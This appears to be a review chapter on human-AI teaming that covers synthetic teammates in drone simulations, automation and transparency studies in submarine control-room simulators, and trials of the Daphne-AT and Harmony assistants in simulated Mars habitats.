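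In a drone simulation described by Cooke, three operators coordinate by headset or text chat to manoeuvre an aircraft and photograph ground targets. Her group's Synthetic Teammate Project replaced the pilot with software. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports on the work between 2011 and 2016 on coordinating human and synthetic teammates. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compares three kinds of crew to learn how human-autonomy teams differ from all-human ones.

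This arrangement requires more of an agent than suggesting routes does. The person taking the photograph may need to know the aircraft's height before it reaches the target, and a good pilot sends that information without being asked. The maritime review discussed earlier found artificial agents weak at volunteering information. An artificial pilot that answers every question correctly can still slow the crew down, because someone has to think of each question first.

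People may also withhold information from the machine. In *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, Cooke and Myers (2013) told some pairs of participants that their third member was a person elsewhere and told others that it was a synthetic agent, although it was human in both cases. In preliminary observations, they found that people ignored the supposed agent and sent it terser messages. Demir, McNeese and Cooke used a similar comparison in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* to study how teams adapt over time.

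If the early observation holds up, the label alone can lead people to share less information with a teammate. The crew who moved the exercise bike might not mention the move even to an assistant that could have used the information. Calling the assistant a crew member might help, but a standing rule to log every change to the cabin would be more dependable.

Cooke and Myers also compared text chat with the voice communication that earlier human crews had used. They noted differences in performance and coordination, particularly because of the lag in chat. A fair test of a synthetic pilot that communicates by text therefore needs human crews who also type, so that the effects of chat are not attributed to the software.

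In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (2019), McNeese, Demir and colleagues had a person secretly play the autonomous pilot. Low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than medium- and high-performing teams did, and the researchers also observed a loss of trust in it. Poor results may have lowered trust, or distrust may have made the teams perform badly. An experimenter could separate these explanations by making some missions harder without changing the pilot.

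### The words people use

Another experiment with a synthetic pilot examined how its human teammates talked about it. The 44 participants worked in pairs, each person in a different role, with the synthetic pilot as the third crew member. The researchers recorded whether participants spoke of the pilot as a person or a thing, then compared these remarks with questionnaire answers and team performance.

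Speaking of the pilot as a person was unrelated to how much people trusted it or how human they thought it was. The researchers suggest that people speak this way to make communication easier. People who more often spoke of the pilot as a thing tended to find it less trustworthy and less human. Neither habit was related to how well the team performed.

Mission control could listen to how crew members refer to the assistant without interrupting anyone. A crew member who starts calling it "that thing" may have a complaint worth hearing, but mission control would learn very little from a friendly "he" or "she".

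The two people in each pair also grew more alike over time in how often they personified the pilot and how much they trusted it. If a whole crew does the same, it could end up with no one who doubts a faulty assistant, and so lose one of its protections against it.

In *Metacognition*, a conference poster from the US Navy's submarine medical laboratory, Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026) examined how the perceived role and accuracy of automated technology affect decisions. People who used technology in the role of a "tool" believed they were more accurate than did people who used it in the role of a "teammate". This may be because people take the credit for what they do with a tool but share it with a teammate.

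The published abstract does not compare these beliefs with people's actual accuracy, and the practical advice depends on that comparison. If both groups were right 80% of the time but the tool users thought they were right 90% of the time, calling the system a tool would have made them overconfident. An overconfident sonar operator may not ask for a second opinion on a contact. If the tool users were in fact right 90% of the time, their confidence was justified, and the word "teammate" may have led the others to doubt good decisions.

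In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, the label barely changed how people rated the AI. The submarine laboratory's result suggests that researchers should also ask people to rate themselves.

### Documents or practice

A crew's training will also shape its view of an assistant. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared ways of introducing people to an agent. Each of the 60 participants, nearly all regular video-game players, flew one aircraft while the agent flew another. Together they had four minutes to find targets, decide which were hostile and identify the hostile ones' weapons. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, so it made sense to send the agent, whose aircraft could take more damage.

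Twenty people read a six-page document explaining how the agent chose its targets and what it did well and badly. Another 20 flew a practice round with it. The rest learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

The average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 points for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the group that had done neither. But the readers and those who had practised were more likely than the third group to send the agent after weapons, most clearly in the first two rounds. By the last two, the third group had begun to work out the same strategy for itself.

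Many of the readers handed all the dangerous work to the agent. This reliably earned about 1,300 points but ruled out the bonus for finishing early, because the agent couldn't identify every weapon in time by itself. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities. Six people in the other two groups avoided that setting because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment during a scored round. The people who had practised also reported more effort and frustration.

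Readers averaged 1.85 correct answers on a three-question quiz about what the agent would do next, people who had practised averaged 1.84, and the third group averaged 1.50. The differences could easily be due to chance. Eight of the readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured training and free experimentation. Experimentation seems especially valuable for an isolated crew, because a simulator before launch is the last place where an engineer can safely find out what the assistant does when given a foolish order. Sending the agent into danger is sensible in a game where a new aircraft appears in the next round, but the documents would need to warn a crew with no spare robot to be more cautious.

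Seven participants steered the agent so closely that they neglected their own aircraft, and some failed the round. A crew would want to discover that habit in training as well.

### From twenty minutes to two years

None of these experiments shows that giving an AI a higher standing improves a team's performance. The clearest improvement came when the drones did more of the labelling, but that changed their function, and participants could have benefited from it even if they thought of the drones as equipment. Gall and Stanton scored every trial but did not report whether scores differed by rank, so their study doesn't show whether rank affected performance. There is better evidence that an AI's standing affects blame, and the submarine laboratory's poster suggests that it also affects self-confidence.

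Some evidence points the other way. Müller and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Walliser, Mead and Shaw. According to its title, perceiving teamwork with an autonomous agent "enhances affect and performance outcomes". Walliser and others later credited team structure and team building with improving human-machine teams. Team building may well help, but it involves more than giving the AI a title, so an agency that wants the benefit should put time into joint training before choosing the AI's rank.

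The sessions were also shorter than the time a Mars crew would spend with its assistant on the first day of training. The drone supervisors spent 20 minutes on their missions, Bowers and colleagues' participants spent 16 minutes on their scored rounds, and Gall and Stanton's players spent at most 16 minutes in the game.

First impressions probably fade with use. One of Gall and Stanton's players at first trusted the agents according to rank but later judged them by the situation, and the differences between Bowers and colleagues' groups shrank within four rounds. A few stars on an avatar are therefore unlikely to still influence a crew after eight months of the assistant's correct and incorrect diagnoses. The effect of a rank with real authority might last longer, because the crew would experience that authority whenever the assistant gave or refused an order.

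Astronauts could blame an AI more or less than laboratory volunteers do. An astronaut who blames the assistant for a ruined pump still has to ask it about the next fault, and she may also blame the colleague who told her to trust it, whereas a volunteer who blames an agent for a lost aircraft goes home and forgets about it.

Researchers could test the effect of an AI's rank with crews who live together for several weeks. Two crews would use the same assistant, one as a junior member and the other as a senior one, and the ranks would switch halfway through. The assistant would give the same number of deliberately wrong diagnoses before and after the switch. The researchers would count how many each crew caught and ask crew members privately who was at fault for the ones they missed.

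## Simulations of the submarine control room

Defence researchers in Britain and Australia have built simulators of a submarine control room, where a team tracks vessels it usually can't see. This is closer to an isolated crew's real work than the short games used in most of the experiments on rank and autonomy. Most of the simulator research studies human teams without an AI, but it shows where an AI could be used. A smaller set of experiments automates part of the job and then makes the automation fail.

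### From sound to a picture

A submerged submarine detects other vessels mainly by listening, because sending out pulses of sound would reveal its position. Listening (passive sonar) gives the direction of a sound (its bearing) and some evidence of the vessel's speed, but not its distance.

The control room crew works out the rest in stages. Sonar operators detect each vessel, or "contact", and classify it as a warship, a fishing boat or a merchant ship. Other operators then estimate the contact's range, course and speed, a process called target motion analysis (TMA). If the submarine is close enough to the surface, someone can raise the periscope and look. A track manager checks the results, decides which contacts matter most and combines them into one picture for the commander.

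Target motion analysis is hard because different situations can produce the same bearings. A contact whose bearing changes slowly may be far away, but it may also be close and moving parallel to the submarine, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. All but the best experts commonly fail to test for the less likely explanation.

If a contact at distance *r* crosses the submarine's line of sight at a relative speed *v*, its bearing changes at a rate of *v* / *r*. A ship 20,000 yards away crossing at 10 knots changes bearing by about 1 degree a minute, and so does a ship 2,000 yards away crossing at 1 knot. To tell them apart, the submarine can turn so that its own movement adds, for example, 5 knots to the crossing speed. The distant ship's bearing then changes about half a degree a minute faster, and the near ship's almost 5 degrees a minute faster. This works only if the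 other ship holds its course and speed in the meantime.

Software can do this arithmetic faster than any operator, but it needs the submarine to turn, and the officer in command may not want to do that while following another vessel. An AI that did TMA would have to ask for manoeuvres, explain what uncertainty each would resolve, and revise its estimate afterwards. The life-support assistant looked most like a teammate when it did this kind of back-and-forth work.

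### Where messages pile up

Roberts, Stanton and Fay recorded ten teams in a simulator at the University of Southampton to see how information moves through a control room (*Go Deeper, Go Deeper*). The 80 participants were mainly students and graduate recruits at defence companies, but one team was made up of serving Royal Navy submariners. After a day of training, each team covertly followed a warship in two scenarios of about 45 minutes. The quiet scenario had four other vessels nearby, while the busy one had nine and began after a near collision had forced the submarine to dive.

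In this simulator two people share most of the track manager's job. A sonar controller supervises the sonar operators, and an operations officer supervises the TMA operators. The researchers transcribed what everyone said and counted the messages, and the averages per team were:

| Station | Messages sent, quiet scenario | Messages sent, busy scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations officer | 167 | 199 |
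| Sonar controller | 132 | 178 |
| Officer of the watch, who directs the team | 94 | 115 |
| TMA operators (two) | 89 | 119 |
| Sonar operators (two) | 84 | 114 |
| Periscope operator | 49 | 33 |
| Ship control | 23 | 30 |

The operations officer and sonar controller sent nearly half of all the messages. The operations officer also received about as many as he or she sent, and in the busy scenario dealt with a message roughly every seven seconds. The sonar operators and TMA operators depended on these two people to relay information between them. Roberts and colleagues think this could create a bottleneck. They suggest seating people who rely on each other together, overlaying sonar bearings on the periscope display, and automating some of the work of combining data from different sensors.

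An AI would be more likely to relieve the two busiest people if it matched sonar contacts with periscope sightings, or checked TMA estimates before they reached the operations officer, than if it detected more contacts. Between the quiet and busy scenarios, sonar detections rose from about 5 to 13 per team, while estimates of range, course and speed from sonar rose only from about 5 to 9. Detection is an obvious use for AI because software can listen to every bearing at once, but finding still more contacts would add to those two people's work.

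The periscope operator had less to do in the busy scenario because the submarine was too deep to use the periscope much. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the operator could help with sonar instead. The flow of information also depends on the mission. A commander wants the raw sonar data when tracking another vessel, but relies more on the finished TMA estimates when returning to periscope depth. Roberts and Stanton, in *Macrocognition in Submarine Command and Control*, compare these two operations with a third, working close to shore. An AI that had learned what to report on one kind of mission could therefore leave out what the commander needs on another.

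Message counts are limited evidence of a bottleneck. A team that talks more might be overloaded, or it might be checking its work. The counts don't show how long any message waited or whether a delay caused a mistake, and the Southampton study did not score the accuracy of each team's picture.

### Scoring the picture

The Control Room Use Simulation Environment (CRUSE), an Australian simulator, scores teams on a measure called tactical picture error. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*, by Michailovs, Pond and colleagues, describes how it is calculated. At each moment, the measure takes the distance between where the team has placed each contact and where the contact really is, adds a penalty if the team is slow to produce an estimate, and weights the errors by how much each contact matters.

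The weight is the product of four scores, for the type of vessel, its range, whether it is approaching, and whether it keeps changing course. A merchant ship scores 1 for type, a fishing boat 2 and a warship 3. A vessel more than 10,000 yards away scores 1 for range, and one within 5,000 yards scores 3. An error of 500 yards in the position of a nearby warship therefore counts as much as an error of 4,500 yards for a distant merchant ship, if both are moving away on steady courses.

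The distance between a ship's true and estimated positions is a sensible measure of a team's work, and researchers could use it to compare crews with and without an AI. But it doesn't cover everything that matters to safety. The distance is the same whether a team places an approaching ship 1,000 yards too far away or 1,000 yards too close, but the first error is more dangerous.

Michailovs and colleagues used CRUSE to test how widely a control room should share data. In the version modelled on current submarines, each console showed mainly data from its own sensor. The rate at which a bearing was changing, the *v* / *r* that TMA depends on, appeared on the sonar console but not on the TMA console, so the TMA operator had to ask for it. The other version gave operators the information they needed, whatever its source.

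In the first study, 16 teams of six novices each took part for nine hours in one day. One team of six experts from an Australian naval base also took part. Sharing more data helped operators keep their situation awareness and build a more accurate picture with less mental effort. A second study, with 16 teams of five novices and more work to do, again found a benefit for situation awareness and for one measure of workload. It did not reproduce the other findings on self-reported workload, nor did it reproduce all the findings on team performance. Changes to the console designs between the studies may explain the differences.

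Better displays can evidently do some of what people might want an AI for. Fay (2023) also found benefits over existing designs in a doctoral thesis that included merging the sonar and TMA displays. But Michailovs and colleagues point out that when operators have to ask for information aloud, everyone in the room can hear which contacts are causing concern and which data conflict. An AI that moved data silently between consoles would take away that chance to overhear problems. It could partly make up for this by announcing conflicts, such as a sonar classification that doesn't match what the periscope operator saw.

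### Advice or action

Shayne Loft, one of the CRUSE researchers, and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have also studied automation with individual participants. In a simplified form of the control room's work called track management, participants watch contacts move on a display, classify them, mark where each will come closest to the submarine, and dive when necessary.

In *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management*, Chen, Visser and colleagues (2017) tested automation that gathered and analysed information, the first two of the four stages in the carbon dioxide example, but left every decision to the person. Across three experiments, they compared automation that was always on, automation that participants could switch on and off, and automation that switched itself on and off according to how busy the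 task was.

When the automation was always on, people performed better and felt less workload than people working without it, but their situation awareness was worse. When people could turn it on and off themselves, performance improved less and awareness still fell. Automation that turned itself on and off reduced awareness without improving performance or lowering workload. This is a concern for the navy ships described earlier, whose designers want support to change between manual and automated modes. All three kinds of automation also made people worse at a task that remained manual but used the same information as the automated tasks.

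Chen and colleagues found that people lost some awareness of the situation but showed no significant loss in return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do a task themselves after the automation that did it fails or is removed.

The next two stages are choosing an action and carrying it out. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2022) assigned participants to work without automation, with automation that recommended how to classify contacts, or with automation that classified the contacts itself. Late in the task, the automation gave wrong advice or entered a wrong classification.

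Recommendations improved classification and lowered workload, but people did worse at the tasks they still had to do by hand. Automation that acted on its own also lowered workload, and classification was perfect until the automation failed because the machine did all of it. People in this group did not do worse on their other tasks. Tatasciore and colleagues also found no decline in situation awareness or return-to-manual performance compared with having no automation.

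Automation that acted by itself had fewer side effects than automation that made recommendations, probably because people have to read, judge and respond to a recommendation, while a completed action needs no attention until it goes wrong. But when the automation failed, people whose automation acted by itself were less likely to notice than those who had received recommendations. Just after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had worked by hand throughout.

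The last result can be reconciled with the finding that return-to-manual performance did not suffer if the difficulty lies in noticing the failure. In that case, operators can take over and classify contacts well once they know the automation has stopped, but until then they will leave the wrong classification in place. Tatasciore and colleagues also warn that performance may suffer until the operator detects the failure. Their abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it doesn't show how much detection a navy would give up for the lower workload.

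### The trade-off, step by step

Researchers expect more automation to improve routine work and make failures worse. A 2014 analysis of earlier experiments by Onnasch and colleagues gave this the name "lumberjack effect", after the tall trees that fall furthest. Suppose a sonar operator on a submarine gets software that classifies contacts for her. The theory predicts this sequence:

1. She stops examining contacts that already have a label, and spends the time on other work.
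2. She knows less about those contacts, so a wrong label is less likely to strike her as odd.
3. When the software starts to make mistakes, she takes longer to notice, and other people meanwhile make decisions based on its labels.
4. Once she takes over, she has to catch up on a situation she hasn't been following, using a skill she has barely practised.

Evidence is mixed on the second step, which predicts lower situation awareness. Chen and colleagues found lower awareness even though their automation made no decisions. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, a review, describes a similar result for route planning, where people did better with automatically proposed paths but were less aware of the situation. Tatasciore and colleagues found no such loss, although their automation acted by itself. If awareness simply fell as the degree of automation rose, their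 participants should have lost more of it than Chen's.

The third step has better support, since the participants whose automation acted for them were the ones who tended to miss its mistake. To estimate roughly how much this could matter at sea, suppose the software enters a wrong label every 20 minutes, and the operator recognises it as wrong whenever she checks it. If she checks half the labels at random, she will catch a mistake after 40 minutes on average. If she checks one in ten, it will take three hours and 20 minutes, by which time the submarine may have dived, turned or come up near the wrong ship.

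Evidence on the fourth step is mixed. Neither submarine study found a general loss in return-to-manual performance. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) did find a difference in simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people who had been using a lower degree of automation resolved it faster than those who had been using a higher one. But an operator has to notice a missed conflict before resolving it, so the delay may belong partly to the third step.

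Griffiths and colleagues also asked participants during the task about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement, to find out whether changes in these predict how well participants take over. If fatigue turned out to slow takeovers, a submarine's watch officer could have the software recommend classifications at the end of a long night instead of entering them itself. But that would give a tired operator more to do, and the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues suggests that the operator's other tasks could suffer.

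These experiments provide very little evidence about loss of practice, because participants who learned to classify contacts that morning had no time to forget how. A submariner who has relied on the software for three months might well classify contacts more slowly when it fails, even after noticing the failure at once. The evidence so far therefore supports giving operators a reason to check the software's work. Random checks like those suggested for the life-support assistant would also keep operators in practice, provided they classified each contact before seeing the software's answer.

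### Explaining the advice

An operator who does look at a recommendation needs some way to judge it. Since 2023, much of the Western Australian group's work has examined transparency, or how much automation shows about what it is doing and why. In a widely used three-level model, the automation shows its goals at the first level, adds its reasons at the second, and at the third adds what it predicts will happen if the operator follows its advice.

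The group tests this with a different task, in which people choose an uninhabited vehicle for a mission. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a version where software called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and another as Plan B. People can accept Plan A or choose Plan B instead. The experiment compared two levels of transparency and two levels of reliability, and measured trust and the accuracy of people's choices. Measuring both is useful because, as with the Army aviators discussed earlier, people's trust may not match what they do.

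*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people used automated advice more accurately when they were given more explanation, but that information about the automation's confidence did not help. A confidence figure tells people when to be careful but not what to check. A sonar operator who reads "fishing boat, 70%" can only believe the number or doubt it. If the display also shows that the software based the label on engine noise and ignored the contact's speed, she can check the speed.

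*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, separated the effects of the recommendation from those of the extra information. Recommendations made people's decisions faster and more accurate. More information made people faster, lowered their workload and raised their trust. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had no recommendation, and those people did seem to scrutinise it more, but it improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. A navy that judged a new display by whether its operators trusted it could therefore approve one that did not improve their decisions.

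*Adaptable Automation Transparency* considers whether operators should choose how much explanation they see. On a long patrol, operators might hide explanations they had read hundreds of times. This would save time with familiar contacts, but they might keep the explanations hidden when an unfamiliar contact appeared. The software could reopen the explanation whenever its reasons differed from the usual ones.

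### Novices and scripted mistakes

The main weakness of this research is that studies in both control-room simulators tested many teams of novices but only one team of experts. Roberts and colleagues say that their submariners' results fell within the range of the other teams. This is reassuring about the simulator but can't show that novices and experts work alike. They also describe an earlier track-management study by Loft and others, which found that students and submariners differed greatly in how quickly they grasped the situation and in the quality of their pictures. Participants in that study had 17 minutes of training, compared with about eight hours at Southampton.

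Research on the general trade-off has the same problem. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in Onnasch and colleagues' analysis included anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that such studies can't support conclusions about complex workplaces. Experts might notice a wrong classification sooner than students because they know what a trawler sounds like, or later because they have seen the software classify many trawlers correctly.

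Relying on students is practical because a first failure surprises each person only once. Each participant provides one useful observation, so an experiment needs many participants, and navies can't easily spare that many sonar operators. A plan by DST, the Australian defence research organisation, included guidelines for testing transparent designs with serving personnel in high-fidelity simulations.

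The simulations were also short. Even the CRUSE teams went home after nine hours, and the Southampton teams spent most of their two days learning the job. Neither simulator reproduced the weeks of broken sleep on a real patrol, or a crew's near-certainty that the next contact will be another fishing boat.

Tatasciore and colleagues decided in advance when their automation would fail, so its failures also did not closely resemble those of a modern AI. Software trained on recordings could classify ships correctly for weeks, then mislabel every vessel with an unfamiliar engine, or nearly every vessel once the submarine entered water that carried sound differently. The operator would be most likely to miss such a run of related mistakes if she had classified few ships herself since leaving port.

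## Simulated space missions in the laboratory and the habitat

The submarine simulators did not reproduce the weeks a crew spends at sea. Habitat studies reproduce some of that time, because volunteers live together for weeks as if travelling to Mars. Researchers at Texas A&M University tested the same AI assistant, Daphne-AT, with students in a laboratory and with crews in HERA, NASA's habitat in Houston. The students resolved many more faults with the assistant than without it, but it made no significant difference to how long the HERA crews took to resolve a fault.

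### How Daphne-AT works

Daphne-AT is a real counterpart to the life-support assistant in the earlier examples. In *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, Selva, Josan and colleagues explain that it receives live readings from HERA's simulated life-support system. It also has a knowledge graph, a network of several hundred entries and links that the researchers took largely from HERA's written procedures. The entries cover components, their possible faults, and the procedures that fix those faults.

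Suppose carbon dioxide starts to rise in the habitat. Daphne-AT deals with it in three steps:

- Detection: it compares the readings with their normal ranges and alerts the crew when carbon dioxide leaves its range.
- Diagnosis: it suggests what could be causing the readings, such as a failure in the unit that removes carbon dioxide.
- Resolution: it finds the procedure for that fault and shows the crew the steps.

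A person still has to do the repair, so Daphne-AT is at about level 4 on O'Neill and colleagues' scale, just too low to count as an autonomous agent. The knowledge graph should let an engineer look up the procedure behind the system's advice, but it also limits that advice to faults that somebody has written down.

According to Dutta, Josan and colleagues in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, the first version of Daphne-AT could not use the crew's own observations. If the readings fitted both a clogged filter and a bad sensor, an engineer who checked the filter and found it clean had no way to tell Daphne-AT. The researchers were developing a version that would ask her to check and would revise its diagnosis based on what she found. The laboratory study and the HERA missions described below both used the first version.

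### Ten faults in a virtual habitat

*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 12 people with backgrounds in science or engineering and an average age of 25. In a 3D simulation of HERA, each participant tried to resolve five life-support faults with Daphne-AT and five without it. The repairs followed the procedures that HERA crews use, so working without Daphne-AT presumably meant finding the right procedure unaided.

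| Average per participant | With Daphne-AT | Without it | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness (SART) | 5.19 | 4.41 | 0.052 |

Participants also took less time with Daphne-AT, and more than 70% of them considered it reliable and trustworthy.

The result for situation awareness just missed the usual threshold for significance. Two parts of the SART score did improve, as participants felt that they understood the situation better (U) and that it demanded less of their attention (D). Both changes raise the total, U − (D − S), so its failure to reach significance may mean that participants also supplied less attention (S) when they had help. That would be harmless when the advice was right, but it would make them less likely to notice when it was wrong.

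They probably had little practice with wrong advice. The faults involved HERA's systems, and Daphne-AT's knowledge graph came largely from HERA's procedures, so it already had information about those systems. A harder test would include a fault missing from the graph.

### Forty-five days in HERA

HERA's windows are screens that show simulated views of space. In GPS Daily's *Hera Crew Successfully Completes 45 day Simulated Journey to Mars*, one crew member recalls the constant white noise of the instruments, and another recalls the comfort of books and board games.

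The first crew to use Daphne-AT stayed from October to December 2021. Each of the four members worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked together on six more complex faults, again using Daphne-AT for three. After this mission, Selva and colleagues reported that all results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. However, those results included the ones from the laboratory, and a single crew provides very little evidence.

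Later missions did not confirm the promising early results. Texas A&M Engineering reports that eight crews of four each spent 45 days in the habitat, and that Daphne-AT did not significantly affect how long they took to resolve faults. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports four missions and 16 participants, so the two accounts may cover different stages of the work.

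### Why the benefit disappeared

Daniel Selva, who leads the project, thinks training and experience probably explain part of the difference. The laboratory participants were graduate students, while the HERA crews included NASA engineers and pilots. The HERA crews also had more time with Daphne-AT and more chances to resolve different faults, although the researchers could present only a limited number of faults.

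Extra practice with an assistant should make it more useful, so practice explains the result only if the crews improved at least as much without the assistant. They could have done so by memorising the faults, since an engineer who has already dealt with two failed scrubbers knows which procedure to open for the third. If so, Daphne-AT should have saved time when a crew first met a fault and hardly any when the fault recurred. Researchers could test this by holding back a few faults until the last week. Those faults would also be a better guide to a Mars mission, because crews most need help with faults they have never seen.

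Experience could have a similar effect by leaving the assistant less time to save. Suppose a student takes 12 minutes to find the cause of a fault and eight to fix it. An assistant that halves diagnosis time cuts the total by 30%. A pilot who finds the cause in four minutes and also takes eight to fix it saves two minutes out of 12, or about 17%. If her repair takes 16 minutes because she is handling real equipment, the saving falls to 10%, which a small study could easily miss.

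An experienced crew may also have good alternatives to AI. *More AI in Space* (2025), a This Week in Space interview with Selva, covers the effect of task complexity and how emergency charts compare with AI. If a wall chart leads a trained engineer to the right procedure in a minute, software has to be very quick to improve on it.

Daphne-AT's speech recognition also got significantly worse in HERA, probably because of echoes, and the system needed help to tell "two" from "to" and "too". Crew members wanted to talk to it while their hands were busy with hardware, but Dutta and colleagues eventually dropped the language interface for the whole campaign. Anyone in the middle of a repair therefore had to go back to a screen, whereas in the laboratory the repair itself was on a screen. If this explains the difference between the two settings, Daphne-AT should help least with faults that need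 a lot of manual work.

The HERA study may also have missed a real effect by chance, as small studies often do. If the laboratory's *p*-value of 0.002 came from a paired *t*-test, the *t* value was about 4.0. Dividing by the square root of 12, the number of participants, gives a rough standardised effect (the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements) of 1.2. The table shows how large the effect would have to be for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

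| Size of study | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 16 people working alone | 0.75 |
| 32 people working alone | 0.5 |
| 4 crews working together | 2.1 |
| 8 crews working together | 1.2 |

A test with sixteen people working alone would almost certainly have detected a benefit as large as the laboratory's, but it could have missed a benefit half that size. A test with four crews, each working together, would probably have missed even the laboratory effect. These estimates are optimistic, since people who live together aren't independent and each had only three faults per condition. The laboratory effect is also measured in faults resolved, while the HERA result is measured in time. Even so, low statistical power is a poor explanation for the complete loss of a large benefit, though it could easily hide a modest one.

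A study of scheduling software in the same HERA campaign had the same difficulty. Sixteen crew members scheduled a day's activities, half of them with extra aids. Those with aids finished 20% faster and made 33% fewer scheduling errors, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had to continue in the next campaign, where *Analog Astronaut Self-Scheduling in NASA's HERA Campaign 7* (2025) examined an aid called "No-Go Zones".

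The HERA results give reason to doubt that the laboratory's gains would carry over to astronauts facing familiar faults, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar faults.

### Trust alone and in company

Josan used Jian's checklist to compare trust in the two settings. The average score was 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 when HERA crew members worked alone and 30.6 when they worked as a group.

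The HERA participants may have been more sceptical of Daphne-AT than the students were, but the difference of 4.7 points is only about 0.4 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to 13, which is compatible with either no difference or considerably lower trust among the HERA participants.

Crew members gave the same assistant higher scores in group sessions than alone. They may have reassured one another, as the pairs who worked with a synthetic pilot seemed to do. But in at least the first mission, the group sessions came later and involved harder faults, so the crew had used Daphne-AT for longer and may have needed it more. To separate these explanations, a study would have to start half the crews with group sessions and use equally difficult faults in both settings.

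A rise in trust would help a crew only if Daphne-AT were reliable enough to justify it, and the trust scores don't measure reliability. A later laboratory experiment varied how often the system was right.

### Does explaining the diagnosis help?

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, divided 30 people into three groups, each working with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed spacecraft faults in two sessions, one with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without. With explanations, participants performed better and reported more trust, situation awareness and confidence in their answers.

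The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust. In Lee and See's terms, trust seems to have had poor resolution. This may be partly because each participant experienced only one level of accuracy and had nothing to compare it with. A crew with a single assistant would also lack a comparison. The experiment, with about ten people in each group, could also have been too small to detect a real difference.

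Explanations could do harm as well as good if they make people trust an inaccurate agent more. Participants performed better, which suggests that the explanations did more than reassure them, but a crew would need to know whether this was also true with the least accurate agent. Researchers could check by counting how often people accepted that agent's wrong diagnoses with and without an explanation.

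Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, then tested how detailed an explanation should be. Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words in one session, and gave numbers and a detailed justification in the other. Half the faults had an uncertain diagnosis, and participants did significantly worse on those. The detailed explanations improved performance most when uncertainty was high.

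This seems to conflict with the finding in the section on submarines that information about an automated adviser's confidence did not help. But the detailed version added both numbers and reasons, so the reasons alone may explain the benefit. A third version, with numbers but no reasons, would show which part matters.

People may not choose the explanation that helps them most. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, compare types of explanation in a simulator where the situation keeps changing, and measure preference, performance, workload, trust and situation awareness. An astronaut may like a one-line explanation because it is quick to read, but do better with one that takes longer. In that case, an agency that asked astronauts to vote on the display could choose the worse one.

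### Harmony in the Utah desert

Harmony is a voice assistant built on a large language model, so it tries to answer almost any question, including ones that no written procedure covers. Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, tested it with seven people aged 21 to 31 who spent two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station, a simulated Mars base in Utah. Users clicked a mouse and spoke, and a laptop program turned their speech into text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote a short answer, which a synthetic voice read out.

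The team had built a version whose language model ran on the laptop, but chose GPT-3.5-turbo during the mission because it gave faster and more relevant answers. That model ran through an internet service, which would be too slow to reach from near Mars. GPT-3.5-turbo is also several generations behind current models, so the quality of its answers is weak evidence of what a newer assistant could do. The crew's changing reactions may be more relevant.

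The crew used Harmony in four sessions. One took place in an ordinary room a week before the mission, and the others on days 4, 8 and 12. The last was outdoors, in a spacesuit, when the crew were very tired. (The paper's timeline puts the day 8 session in the science laboratory, while its text puts it outside.)

After each session, crew members rated 13 aspects of Harmony on a scale from −3 to 3, where anything above 0.8 counts as positive. Every average was positive, but the aspects changed in different ways:

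- Attractiveness, visual appeal and stimulation rose. Stimulation, meaning how interesting and enjoyable Harmony was, went from 1.64 on day 4 to 2.18 on day 12.
- Usefulness, novelty, adaptability, the feeling of being in control and the trustworthiness of the answers fell.
- Efficiency rose at first and then fell.
- Ease of learning, intuitive use, perceived value and trust fell at first and then recovered.

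"Trust" in this questionnaire means confidence that Harmony will keep personal data safe, which is narrower than the definition used so far. Ratings of how trustworthy its answers were, which are closer to a measure of reliability, fell. The crew apparently liked Harmony more as they came to find it less useful, so a mission controller who asked only whether they enjoyed using it would be misled.

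Crew members complained that Harmony did not adapt to them. Novices wanted more detail, while people who knew the subject wanted a summary.

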